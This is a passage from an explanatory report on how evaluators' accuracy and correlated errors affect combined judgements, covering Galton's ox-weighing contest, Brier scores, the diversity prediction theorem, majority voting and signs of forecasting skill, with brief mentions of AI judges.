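# How differences in skill, thinking style and background among evaluators affect their combined judgement

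## What is being combined, and how can evaluators differ?

Hospitals, forecasting sites, exam boards and companies that train language models often ask several people the same question and combine their answers into one. The quality of the combined answer depends on how accurate each person is and whether they all make the same mistakes. Statisticians have studied how to combine answers for more than a century, and their best-known example comes from a cattle show in Plymouth.

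Visitors to the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition could pay sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, with prizes for the closest guesses. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards, discarded thirteen as defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, reported that one in twenty guesses fell at or below 1,074 lb and one in twenty at or above 1,293 lb. The dressed ox weighed 1,197 lb, which was also the arithmetic average of the guesses. The median guess was 1,208 lb, about 1% too high.

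These figures differ slightly from those in most retellings. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets and found that Galton had mistakenly printed 1,207 lb for the middle guess and 1,198 lb for the ox. The worksheets also show how much worse the individuals did. A quarter of them guessed 1,162 lb or less and another quarter guessed 1,236 lb or more, so about half missed by at least 35 lb. Exactly one card had the right weight, and nobody could have known beforehand which one.

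Each competitor was an evaluator, meaning a person or, nowadays, an AI model that gives an estimate, forecast, grade or label. A panel, or crowd, is a set of evaluators whose separate judgements are combined by a rule, and the aggregate is the combined judgement. For numbers, the usual rules are the mean (the arithmetic average) and the median (the middle value in the ranking). Galton preferred the median on democratic grounds, since a majority of the voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. In a letter to *Nature* three weeks later, Galton (1907) added the practical reason that removing one guess moves the median by only half a place in the ranking, but can move the mean a long way in a small group.

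A classroom exercise shows how far. Jack Soll, a professor at Duke University, asks his students how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. According to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, in *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, the guesses run from $20 to $2,000, the mean comes to $70 and the truth is $69. In a class of fifty, one student who wrote $2,000 instead of $69 would push the mean up by almost $39 and barely disturb the median, so a mean that lands within a dollar owes something to luck. Where the answers are categories and not numbers, the usual rule is the majority vote, which picks the label that most evaluators chose. (With more than two options the winner may have less than half the votes.)

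### Questions with and without a correct answer

"How heavy is this ox?" is a factual question, because the ox had a weight and the organisers could check every card against it. Forecasting questions are also factual, although their answers arrive later. "Is this remark offensive?" is an evaluative question, because two people can fully understand the remark and still disagree about it without either being mistaken.

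Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe the difference statistically by treating a label as a measurement. In their model for factual questions, a person's label equals the item's true label plus an error, which comes from the item's difficulty, the labeller's lasting tendencies, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. For hate speech or sentiment, they let the "true" label itself differ between labellers. Under the factual model, all disagreement comes from error, but when true labels can differ, some of it is information the researcher wants.

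On a factual question, a better aggregate is one that is closer to the truth. On an evaluative question there is no such distance to measure, so an aggregate has to be judged by how fairly it represents what people think. Suppose that sixty people in a hundred find a joke harmless and forty find it insulting. A majority vote would label the joke "harmless", and anyone who saw only the label wouldn't know that forty people disagreed. A fair aggregate would report the split. It would also need the right hundred people, because no aggregation rule can recover the views of a group that wasn't asked.

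Splits like this are common. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that labellers' agreement was only 27% in a well-known collection of emotion labels and 46% in one of hate speech labels, on scales where 100% is perfect agreement. It warns that forcing a single true label on such tasks can bias the results. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) objects that when labellers disagree, majority voting turns subjective assessments into datasets "presented as objective truth".

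The wording of a question does not always determine which kind it is. A moderation team may write a rulebook that defines "offensive" and train its labellers to apply it, which *Beyond Black-Box Labels* calls a prescriptive approach. A labeller can then be wrong, at least by the rulebook. A descriptive approach would ask people whether they themselves find the same remarks offensive and record how their answers vary.

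### Bias, noise and the Brier score

Errors on factual questions can lean in a consistent direction, which is bias, or scatter, which is noise. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate the difference with teams of friends at a shooting range, each team sharing one rifle. If the gunsight is bent, the shots land close together but off centre. If the friends are poor shots, the holes scatter around the bull's-eye. This scatter is visible even from the back of the target, where nobody can see the bull's-eye, so researchers can measure noise without knowing the truth. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of asylum applications randomly assigned to judges, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. One person's judgements can also vary. Software developers who estimated the same job on two different days gave figures that differed by 71%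 on average.

The Plymouth guesses were noisy but unbiased, with a standard deviation of about 62 lb around a correct mean. Averaging works well for such a crowd because the high guesses offset the low ones. In Soll's nickel exercise, one student misses by $45 on average, the mean of two students by $35, and the mean of three by $30. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that everybody shares. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) applied a range of combining rules to four years of geopolitical forecasts and found that simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise. Their model also includes the amount of relevant information each forecaster holds, which averaging can handle poorly. When two people disagree because one of them knows something the other doesn't, averaging dilutes that knowledge as if it were noise.

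An examiner who is habitually lenient has a bias. On a panel where some members are lenient and others harsh, these individual biases look like noise from outside and partly cancel when the scores are averaged. Averaging leaves only the bias that members share, so error correlation (how far two evaluators tend to be wrong on the same items and in the same direction) matters as well as individual accuracy.

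Probability forecasts need a yardstick of their own, since a forecaster who gives 70% is never plainly right or plainly wrong. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a 70% forecast of an event that happens:

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

Lower scores are better. If the event had not happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.49. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* notes that someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% can expect to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by saying 70%, compared with 0.30 by saying 100% and 0.25 by saying 50%.

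Some sources double the score. The meteorologist Brier devised the original formula for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It adds the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", so scores on yes-or-no questions are twice as large and the worst possible is 2. The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open still uses this version, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, and gives the 70% forecast 0.18. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) halves the sum and flips the sign, so that high scores are good. Mixing up the versions can mislead badly. Ten rain forecasts in Brier's paper scored 0.19, which is very good on his doubled scale, where constant 50% answers earn 0.5, but would be unimpressive on the single scale, where they earn 0.25. From here on, "Brier score" means the single version, from 0 to 1, and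 doubled scores are labelled as such.

### How well ordinary crowds do

People retell the stories of the ox and the nickels because the crowd did so well in them. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) tested crowds more generally. Student volunteers assembled 1,000 questions, 20 in each of 50 subjects, on topics such as dog breeds, celebrities' ages and the Academy Awards. On the paid-task site Mechanical Turk, 1,707 people in the United States gave about 510,000 responses. The researchers took the crowd's answer to be the median for numerical questions and the most popular option for multiple-choice ones, then ranked it among the individuals' answers.

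Among people who saw nobody else's replies, the crowd ranked on average at the 66th percentile on numerical questions and the 60th on multiple-choice ones, only moderately better than the typical member. The multiple-choice figure understates the crowd's performance because of ties. If 80% of people pick the right option and the crowd does too, the crowd ties for first place with all of them and ranks near the 60th percentile, though nobody beat it. The crowd got 72% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

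When scores were combined over a whole subject of twenty questions, the crowd's average rank rose to the 86th or 87th percentile. Its individual answers were no better than before, but they were steadily somewhat above average, while even the best individuals were erratic and sometimes did badly. Over twenty questions, the crowd's small advantage accumulated. The rise was smaller in subjects where some people reliably knew more than others. The crowd gained 32 percentile points between the single question and the whole subject on the retail prices of products, where hardly anyone stood out consistently. It gained 13 on the populations of countries, where a knowledgeable minority kept beating it.

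Simoiu and colleagues tried to avoid questions on which everybody or nobody could be an expert, so their figures apply to questions between those extremes. Over a series of such questions, an unselected crowd does better than most of its members but worse than the real experts, where any exist. This is the baseline that a more careful choice of evaluators has to improve on.

### What sets one evaluator apart from another

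One of Galton's readers, F. H. Perry-Coste, wrote to *Nature* that most competitors at such shows were probably butchers, farmers and other cattle men, so Galton had recorded the voice of experts (*vox expertorum*) rather than the voice of the people. Galton doubted this because there were so many entries and the highest and lowest guesses were so wild. But he admitted he had no facts on the point and proposed that future cards include a line for "Occupation".

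Perry-Coste had in mind skill, a stable tendency to be accurate on one kind of question. The restriction to one kind matters because, in the 1,000-question study, some people did well on country populations, but no comparable group was evident for retail prices. Skill can be seen in a record of past answers. Chew and colleagues distinguish lasting traits, such as skill, from passing states. In their example, a labeller with medical knowledge judges a claim about vitamin D correctly every time, while another gets it wrong every time. Someone tired or distracted may judge a claim about the planets correctly on one occasion and incorrectly on the next.

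Cognitive ability is how well a person reasons, and researchers measure it with tests that have right and wrong answers, such as pattern puzzles. Cognitive style is how a person habitually thinks, such as whether they stop to reflect or look for evidence against their own opinion. Researchers mostly measure style with questionnaires in which people describe themselves, so the scores reflect partly what people do and partly how they like to see themselves. People can't raise their score on a puzzle test by describing themselves favourably.

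A thinking mode is a way of judging that people adopt for a single task in response to instructions such as "write down your first impression" or "list the reasons on both sides before you answer". Experimenters can randomly assign modes and measure their effects. They cannot assign cognitive style, which is a trait, so when reflective people turn out to be more accurate, the cause may be something that tends to accompany reflection, most obviously cognitive ability.

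Evaluators also differ in demographic background, such as age, sex, ethnicity, nationality and schooling. This is easy to record, but on a factual question it is at best a proxy for experience or belief. Perry-Coste knew of a butcher's son, not yet thirteen, who was already among the best judges of cattle in his district. Sorting competitors by age would put that boy with the novices. His father's trade would be a better clue to his skill, and his past guesses would be better still. On an evaluative question, group membership can matter in its own right, since the purpose may be to learn what the group's members think.

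People who call a panel "diverse" may mean that its members differ in skill, thinking style or background, and evidence about one of these differences does not carry over to the others. Members of very different ages, for example, may have had the same training and make the same mistakes. The same problem arises with an AI judge, a language model used as an evaluator. Its designers can give it a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person of a given background or role, but the prompt alone does not give the model any of the experience that background is a proxy for.

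### Combining answers and talking them over

The Plymouth competitors each wrote down their own guess, "uninfluenced by oratory and the like", as Galton put it. Members of a jury or a hospital case conference instead talk until they reach a common answer. Medicine uses both methods. Of the fifteen studies that *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* sorts by method, eight had experts discuss the case, six collected independent judgements and combined them afterwards, and one compared the two. In this report, "panel" means a group of evaluators who judge separately and whose judgements are combined by a rule.

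Discussion can correct errors that a majority vote would preserve, but it can also lead people to abandon the right answer. In *Group decision making*, Collins describes an experiment, published by Thorndike in 1938, in which people answered questions alone and then in groups. Groups chose the right answer 79% of the time when most members had been right alone, and 44% of the time when most had been wrong. Per hundred questions, discussion overturned about 13 correct majorities and corrected about 17 mistaken ones, so it was only slightly more accurate than majority voting, at 66% against 62%.

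Many real arrangements lie in between. Some forecasters in the tournament that Satopää and colleagues analysed debated in teams, yet each still submitted their own forecast. Simoiu and colleagues allowed no conversation, but showed some participants the three latest answers, others the three most confident ones, and others the crowd's running consensus. Showing the latest or most confident answers made no clear difference. Showing the consensus lowered the crowd's rank on multiple-choice questions, across whole subjects, from the 87th percentile to the 80th. This was because when the first three people happened to answer poorly, later participants who could see the consensus anchored on it, and the crowd never recovered.

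## Why do both accuracy and shared error matter?

Some short algebra shows how much evaluators' combined judgement is worsened by errors they share, such as those they pick up from a poor consensus. It starts with a single question that every evaluator has already answered.

### Crowd error, individual error and spread

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people estimate 80, 110 and 125. Their mean is 105, so the crowd misses by 5, a squared error of 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The estimates lie 25 below their mean, 5 above it and 20 above it, so their variance (the average squared distance from their own mean) is (625 + 25 + 400) / 3 = 350. The three results fit together:

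25 = 375 − 350

This is no coincidence. For any set of estimates,

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

The social scientist Scott Page made this equation famous as the diversity prediction theorem. The proof treats each person's error as the sum of two parts, the difference between their estimate and the crowd's mean, and the crowd's own error. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term, which is twice their product. Differences from a mean add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel in the average. The average squared error is therefore the variance of the estimates plus the crowd's squared error.

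Since a variance is never negative, the crowd's squared error can't exceed the average member's. But most members can still do better than the crowd. Suppose the correct answer is 100, four people give that answer, and a fifth answers 200. The mean is 120, so the crowd's squared error is 400. That is well below the average individual squared error of 2,000, yet four of the five people beat the crowd. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, report a real case in which about 85% of the individuals did better than the crowd.

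When errors are not squared, averaging helps only if the estimates bracket the truth, meaning that they fall on opposite sides of it. If the true value is 100, the estimates 80 and 110 miss by 15 on average, but their mean of 95 misses by only 5. The estimates 110 and 125 are both too high, so their mean misses by 17.5, the same as their average miss.

The minus sign in the theorem tempts people to conclude that more variety always means less error, a reading that *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) also describes. The political theorist Hélène Landemore went further and wrote that a unit of extra diversity reduces the crowd's error by as much as a unit of extra ability. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) calls this a serious mathematical error, because the terms of the equation do not move separately. (The Hong-Page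 theorem itself is a different result, about problem-solvers who take turns at improving a solution.)

More variety among estimates lowers the crowd's squared error only when it adds less to the average individual squared error than to the variance. If, in the three estimates, the 80 becomes 60 and the 125 becomes 145, the variance rises from 350 to 1,217. The average individual squared error rises by the same amount, from 375 to 1,242, so the crowd's squared error stays at 25. If instead the 80 stays the same and the 125 becomes 185, the variance rises to 1,950, but the average individual squared error rises by more, and the crowd's squared error increases from 25 to 625.

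The same equation applies to changes over time. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) states that the change in average individual error equals the change in the crowd's error plus the change in variance. Suppose the three people talk and revise their estimates to 95, 105 and 115. All three are now closer to the truth, and their average squared error has fallen from 375 to 92. Their mean is still 105, so the crowd is no more accurate than before, and the entire drop in individual error came from a loss of variance.

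Records of real forecasts also show that more disagreement does not necessarily make the average more accurate. Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks a few dozen economists to predict American economic statistics for its Survey of Professional Forecasters. Reia and Fontanari found that the mean of the survey's nominal GDP forecasts from 1968 to 2019 tended to be further from the truth when the economists disagreed more. Nash (2014), in *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error*, found the same pattern in 3,053 surveys of economists.

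Disagreement need not be the cause of error in the mean, since a hard question increases both. Forecasts for the current quarter were about three times as accurate as forecasts for a year ahead, and one-fourth as dispersed. Reia and Fontanari analysed the near and distant forecasts separately, but some quarters are also harder to forecast than others. A wide spread of answers is therefore a reason to trust the mean less, but it doesn't show whether a more uniform panel would have done better on the same question.

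### How shared error limits a panel

The diversity prediction theorem describes one question, after the truth is known. Anyone choosing a panel needs the error to expect over many future questions. Suppose that every judge is unbiased and has the same error variance, s², and that every pair of judges has the same error correlation, r. When r is positive, each judge's error behaves like the sum of a shared part, which is the same for everybody on a given question, and a private part. The shared part has variance r × s² and the private part has the rest, (1 − r) × s². Averaging n judges leaves the shared part as it was and divides the private variance by n:

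variance of the mean = r s² + (1 − r) s² / n = s² [1 + (n − 1) r] / n

If s² = 100, a judge typically misses by about 10. The mean of ten judges with uncorrelated errors has an error variance of 100 / 10 = 10, so it typically misses by about 3. If their errors correlate at 0.3, the variance is 100 × 3.7 / 10 = 37, and the typical miss is about 6. Recruiting more judges hardly helps, because the shared part of the error has a variance of 30, which adding judges doesn't reduce.

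| Number of judges | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 44 | 68 | 84 |
| 10 | 10 | 37 | 64 | 82 |
| 20 | 5 | 33.5 | 62 | 81 |
| 100 | 1 | 30.7 | 60.4 | 80.2 |
| Floor | 0 | 30 | 60 | 80 |

*Error variance of the panel's mean when each judge's own error variance is 100.*

One source of this floor is information that all the judges hold. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) calls the result "shared information bias" and notes that it does not diminish as the crowd grows. This differs from the constant bias of a panel that always guesses 5 too high, which adds 5² = 25 to every figure in the table but which an organiser who knows about it can remove by subtracting 5. No fixed correction can remove a shared error that is 5 too high on one question and 5 too low on the next.

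Professional economists' forecasts share much of their error, which limits how much averaging can help. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) fitted the formula to the Philadelphia survey from 1968 to 2023. They estimated error correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead the economists were forecasting. Compared with using one forecaster, averaging five cut the expected squared error by 13–16% for growth and 28–34% for inflation. Averaging fifteen cut it by 15–19% and 33–39%. Averaging helped more with inflation because the economists' errors were less correlated.

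No real panel has equal correlations throughout, and these economists' errors failed a formal test of equality. But Diebold and colleagues proved that the formula is still exact for the average panel of a given size if s² is the average variance and r is the average covariance divided by s². They also showed that, whatever the correlation, adding an eleventh judge brings less than 2% of the improvement from adding the second. Both results apply to panels drawn at random from the same pool. Some panels of five are much better than others, and an organiser who can identify the better ones can gain more by choosing well than by adding members.

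### Counting effective votes

The same formula gives a convenient measure of redundancy. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges, each as accurate as the panel's members, whose mean would be as accurate as the panel's. With m independent judges the variance is s² / m. Setting this equal to the panel's variance gives

m = n / [1 + (n − 1) r]

Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.3 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 2.7 independent votes. As the panel grows, this effective number of votes approaches 1 / r, or 3.3, where r is the correlation. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) credits the statisticians Clemen and Winkler with working out this equivalence for expert advice in 1985. Researchers now also use the measure for panels of AI judges, and Kohli (2026) named a paper, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, after one such result.

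A panel's effective number of votes can rise while its combined judgement gets worse. Suppose the ten judges become careless and each adds private noise with a variance of 100. Each judge's error variance is now 200, of which 30 is still shared, so the error correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and the effective number of votes rises from 2.7 to 4.3. But the error variance of the panel's mean also rises, from 37 to 47. The correlation fell only because each judge became less accurate, so anyone who chose panels by correlation alone would choose the less accurate panel.

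### When does a weaker judge help?

Suppose an organiser has one good judge, whose errors have a standard deviation of 10, and is thinking of averaging that judge's estimates with those of somebody less accurate. If the newcomer's errors have standard deviation t, the average of the two has an error variance of

(100 + t² + 2 × r × 10 × t) / 4

The good judge alone has an error variance of 100, so the average is better only if t² + 20rt is less than 300. Solving for t gives

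t < 10 × (√(r² + 3) − r)

If the two judges' errors are uncorrelated, the newcomer can have a standard deviation of up to 17.3, or three times the good judge's variance when squared, and still improve the result. At a correlation of 0.5 the limit falls to 13.0, and at 0.9 it falls to 10.5, so the newcomer must be nearly as accurate as the good judge. Negative correlation raises the limit because the two judges often err in opposite directions. At −0.5, a newcomer with a standard deviation of 23 would still help.

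Averaging in a newcomer whose errors have a standard deviation of 15 lowers the error variance to 81 if the errors are uncorrelated, but raises it to 119 if they correlate at 0.5. The newcomer is equally skilled in both cases, so the organiser couldn't tell from a record of individual accuracy which case applied.

These limits assume equal weights. An organiser who knew the variances and the correlation exactly could give the weaker judge less weight, and would then gain something from any newcomer with a standard deviation below 10 / r, which is 20 at a correlation of 0.5 and 11.1 at 0.9. In practice the organiser has to estimate these quantities from past answers, and simple averages often beat weights estimated this way. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Most researchers blame errors in the estimated weights, but Elliott and Liao (2025) point out in *Combining Forecasts*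 that this explanation works only if the best possible weights would have gained little over equal ones.

### Majority votes

Variances suit numerical estimates, but for a choice between two options, the classic result is the jury theorem of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. It assumes that one option is correct, that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of picking it, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 100% as an odd-numbered group grows.

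Suppose nine people vote independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right when at least five of them are, which happens 90% of the time. With three such voters the majority would be right 78% of the time, and with twenty-five, 98%. When individuals are wrong more often than right, the majority is less accurate than they are. If nine voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time.

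Independence is the hardest assumption of Condorcet's jury theorem to meet, since voters may share information, culture or ideology. Lundberg (2017) cites Ladha's 1992 result that the theorem still holds if the average correlation between votes falls to zero as the group grows. But recruiting more people who read the same newspaper does not lower the average correlation.

Suppose nine voters are each right 70% of the time. On three questions in ten they all copy the same newspaper, which is also right 70% of the time, and on the other seven they vote independently. The correlation between any two voters' errors is then 0.3. The majority is right on 70% of the copied questions and 90% of the others, or 84% overall. Adding more voters could not raise this above 91%, because they would all still copy the newspaper's mistakes.

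A larger group can do worse than a smaller one. Suppose voters are right 80% of the time on easy questions, which make up three quarters of the total, and 40% of the time on hard ones. Each voter is right 70% of the time overall, but their errors are correlated because the hard questions mislead most of them at once. Majority accuracy peaks at just over 80% with eleven voters. It is 79% with twenty-five and falls towards 75% as the group grows, because a very large group gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong.

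Mirta Galesic and colleagues modelled this situation more fully. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016), they found that groups of about five to seven are likely to do best when an expert panel faces mostly easy decisions and a few difficult ones. The best size depends on how hard the difficult decisions are and how often they come up. By contrast, when equally good judges make numerical estimates, the expected error of the mean never rises as the panel grows, though adding more judges eventually reduces it very little.

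### The best mix depends on the size of the panel

Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if the weighted average of its members' judgements has a lower expected squared error than the judgement of one member picked at random. The draw may give more skilled members a higher chance of being picked. Their model allows for members who are biased, differ in skill and make correlated judgements.

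They concluded that a crowd is wisest when its members' judgements are as negatively correlated as possible, so the best judge to add is the one who differs most from the rest. Adding such a judge is like hedging an investment with an asset that does well when the others do badly, and independence is only second best. However, strong negative correlation isn't possible across a large panel. The errors of two equally noisy judges can have a correlation of −1 and cancel completely, but the average correlation among ten such judges can't go below −1/9, because the variance of their mean would then be negative.

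Davis-Stober and colleagues use "wisest" for the crowd that improves most on its own members, which may not be the most accurate crowd available. Two judges with an error variance of 400 each and a correlation of −0.5 have a mean with a variance of 100, an improvement of 300. Two judges with an error variance of 64 each and a correlation of 0.5 have a mean with a variance of 48, an improvement of only 16. The first pair is therefore the wiser crowd, even though the second gives the better answer. When Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on sports betting, they found a crowd that was biased and not particularly accurate, yet still wiser than the individuals in it.

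They also found that a weighted average nearly always beats trying to pick the best member, even when the members are biased. The exception is when the organiser knows for certain who the best member is.

Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, looked for the mix of forecasters that gives the smallest group error. They sorted forecasters into types. Members of a type are equally accurate, and their errors have a higher covariance with one another than with those of other types, where covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. They proved that the most accurate type should be the majority in a small group, but that the type with the least covariance among its own members should make up most of a large group.

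Suppose a forecasting panel can recruit economists, who all use similar models, and shopkeepers, who each go by their own sales. An economist has an error variance of 100 and a shopkeeper 200. The covariance is 50 between two economists, 20 between two shopkeepers, and 10 between an economist and a shopkeeper. The best panel of three has two economists and one shopkeeper, with an error variance of 60. The best panel of nine has three economists and six shopkeepers, with an error variance of 34, compared with 56 for nine economists. In a very large panel, the ideal share of economists falls to one in five.

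In a panel of three, most of each member's private error remains after averaging, so the shopkeepers' noise adds a lot to the panel's error. In a panel of hundreds, private error nearly disappears and only the covariances matter. A very large panel of economists could not get its error below 50, while one of shopkeepers could reach 20 and the best mixture could reach 18. That mixture still includes some economists because their errors have so little in common with the shopkeepers'.

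*The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* (Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2015), which again allows for biased members, later gave a more precise account of the trade-off for large groups. It showed that diversity trades off linearly against accuracy when one chooses the best composition, so a given loss of accuracy always takes the same amount of extra diversity to offset. All these results treat the variances and correlations as known. An organiser with only a short record of past answers has to estimate them, and correlations need more data than accuracy does, since ten candidates have ten error variances but forty-five pairwise correlations.

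### Why experts make the same mistakes

Experts' answers tend to be highly correlated. In one study that Broomell and Budescu describe, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year, using the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

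These are correlations between answers, not errors, so they don't belong in the formulas above. Two perfect experts would agree on everything and share no error. If two experts' answers each correlate at 0.8 with the truth and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate at 0.64 with each other. Broomell and Budescu therefore asked whether experts agree simply because they are accurate. They calculated the lowest correlation two experts can have at a given level of accuracy, and found that their model typically predicted much higher correlations.

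In Broomell and Budescu's model, an expert's opinion is a weighted average of cues, such as test results or past stock prices, plus random error. Two experts can agree because they weight the cues similarly or because the cues are correlated. Broomell and Budescu found that correlation between the cues usually matters more, and increasingly so as the number of cues grows. For example, one doctor might assess an infection mainly by the patient's temperature and another mainly by a blood test. If fever and blood count usually rise together, the doctors' assessments will too.

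Broomell and Budescu simulated four groups of 1,000 experts, all with the same eight cues. Some experts spread their weights across the cues and others relied on a single one, although all agreed on which four cues mattered most. These differences in weighting had little effect on how closely the experts' answers agreed.

The researchers also tested the model on sixteen fantasy-baseball enthusiasts, who rated unnamed players from four or five statistics each. Participants' ratings correlated at 0.88 in the group whose statistics were most closely related (an average correlation of 0.74), and at 0.61 in the group whose statistics were least related (0.27). Of the two groups in between, the one with less closely related statistics showed closer agreement, so the statistics were not the only influence. The model predicted the order of all four groups, but its weights and noise levels were estimated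 from the same people's ratings, which made the test easier, and the groups were tiny.

Training and conversation add to the overlap. Broomell and Budescu quote earlier analysts who pointed out that experts have often learned the same methods, and that they use the same statistical aids, read the same public reports and hear one another's views. If shared evidence is usually the stronger influence, an organiser who wants different errors should look first for people who have seen different evidence, then for people who would weigh the same evidence differently.

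Shared evidence can still make each individual more accurate. Da and Huang, in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where users forecast companies' earnings, and tracked how much public information each user viewed before forecasting. Users who viewed more of it gave less weight to their private information. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate because it no longer included useful private information.

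## How can skilled evaluators be identified?

An organiser who wants accurate judges has to infer their accuracy from signs such as past scores, test results or degrees. Most of the evidence about these signs comes from forecasting tournaments, in which hundreds or thousands of people give probabilities for the same political and economic events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The Good Judgment Project ran from 2011 to 2015 in seasons of about nine months, each with more than a hundred questions. After each season, researchers ranked the forecasters and called the top 2% "superforecasters".

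*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) gathers 89 correlations from 16 manuscripts, each between forecasting accuracy and some sign of skill. The median correlation was 0.23, or 0.20 without the signs that depend on past accuracy. The studies differ in their questions, participants and scoring, so small differences between their correlations mean little.

### Past accuracy

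Past accuracy is the best sign of future accuracy. One analysis covered 515 Good Judgment forecasters, who each forecast repeatedly on an average of 43 questions. The researchers split each person's questions at random into two halves, and scores on the two halves correlated at 0.75.

An organiser who hires forecasters on last year's results should expect their ranks to be less consistent than they are between random halves of the questions. Ranks in one season correlated with ranks in the next at only 0.37 to 0.44. Random halves include questions from the same months, so the correlation between them probably also reflects how hard each person was working at the time. In prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes and organisers rank them by their earnings, the correlation between seasons was lower, at 0.18 to 0.25.

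Diligence is part of lasting forecasting skill. When Atanasov and Himmelstein scored only each person's final forecast on a question, scores on the two halves of the questions correlated at 0.83, compared with 0.68 for first forecasts. They suggest that final forecasts reflect how much effort people put into updating, which is a stable habit. Forecasters who revised in small steps did better on other questions than those who made big jumps (a correlation of 0.45), and frequent updaters did better than infrequent ones (0.32).

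### Choosing ten people from a hundred

Suppose an organiser ranks a hundred candidates by some sign of skill and takes the top ten. If the sign and later accuracy both follow bell curves, those ten will average about 1.73 standard deviations above the mean on the sign and r × 1.73 above the mean in later accuracy, where r is the correlation between the two.

| Correlation with later accuracy | A sign of about this strength | Average later standing of the chosen ten | How many of the later top ten they include |
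|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Self-rated expertise | 50th percentile | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | A weak political quiz | 57th | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | The typical sign | 64th | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | A good reasoning test | 70th | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | Last season's rank | 76th | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | Accuracy on a random half of the same questions | 90th | 5.1 |

*Expected results of choosing ten candidates from a hundred, rounded.*

A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variance in accuracy, but it is enough to raise the chosen ten from the 50th percentile to the 64th, and it takes only a short test. Even a correlation of 0.75 misses about half of the ten people who later score best. Some of them are missed because of luck in the later scores, which no sign could predict.

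### Reasoning, knowledge and credentials

Scores on reasoning tests mostly correlate with forecasting accuracy at 0.15 to 0.30. Some tests ask people to complete a pattern of shapes or numbers. The Cognitive Reflection Test uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Atanasov and Himmelstein combined four reasoning tests into one score, which correlated with accuracy at 0.27. The two free tests did just as well without the two commercial ones, at 0.28. Questionnaires about cognitive style generally did worse than any of these tests.

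Such correlations depend on who takes part. In a tournament that admitted only people with an IQ above 140, the remaining differences in IQ would be too small to predict much, although intelligence might still matter a great deal for forecasting. Tournaments that attract clever volunteers have a milder form of the same problem.

Knowing the subject helps a little. Scores on political quizzes correlated with accuracy at 0.10 to 0.20. The higher values came from the Good Judgment data that Mellers and colleagues (2015) analysed in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*.

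Credentials are worse predictors of accuracy. In the Good Judgment data, holding an advanced degree had a correlation of 0.01 with accuracy. In medical forecasting, one study found no correlation between accuracy and the h-index, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it, and another found a correlation of 0.15. Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise were consistent from one set of questions to another, with a correlation of 0.97, but had no correlation with accuracy. An organiser who asked for volunteers with relevant expertise would therefore reliably get the same confident people, who would be no more accurate than the rest.

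Experts may still forecast well. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists to forecast catastrophes and the developments that might lead to them. The superforecasters were selected for their record on other subjects, and the specialists for their knowledge of these ones. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that have since resolved, though that is too few to rule out a modest gap. Similar group averages also don't help an organiser tell a good specialist from a poor one.

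### When a track record overtakes a questionnaire

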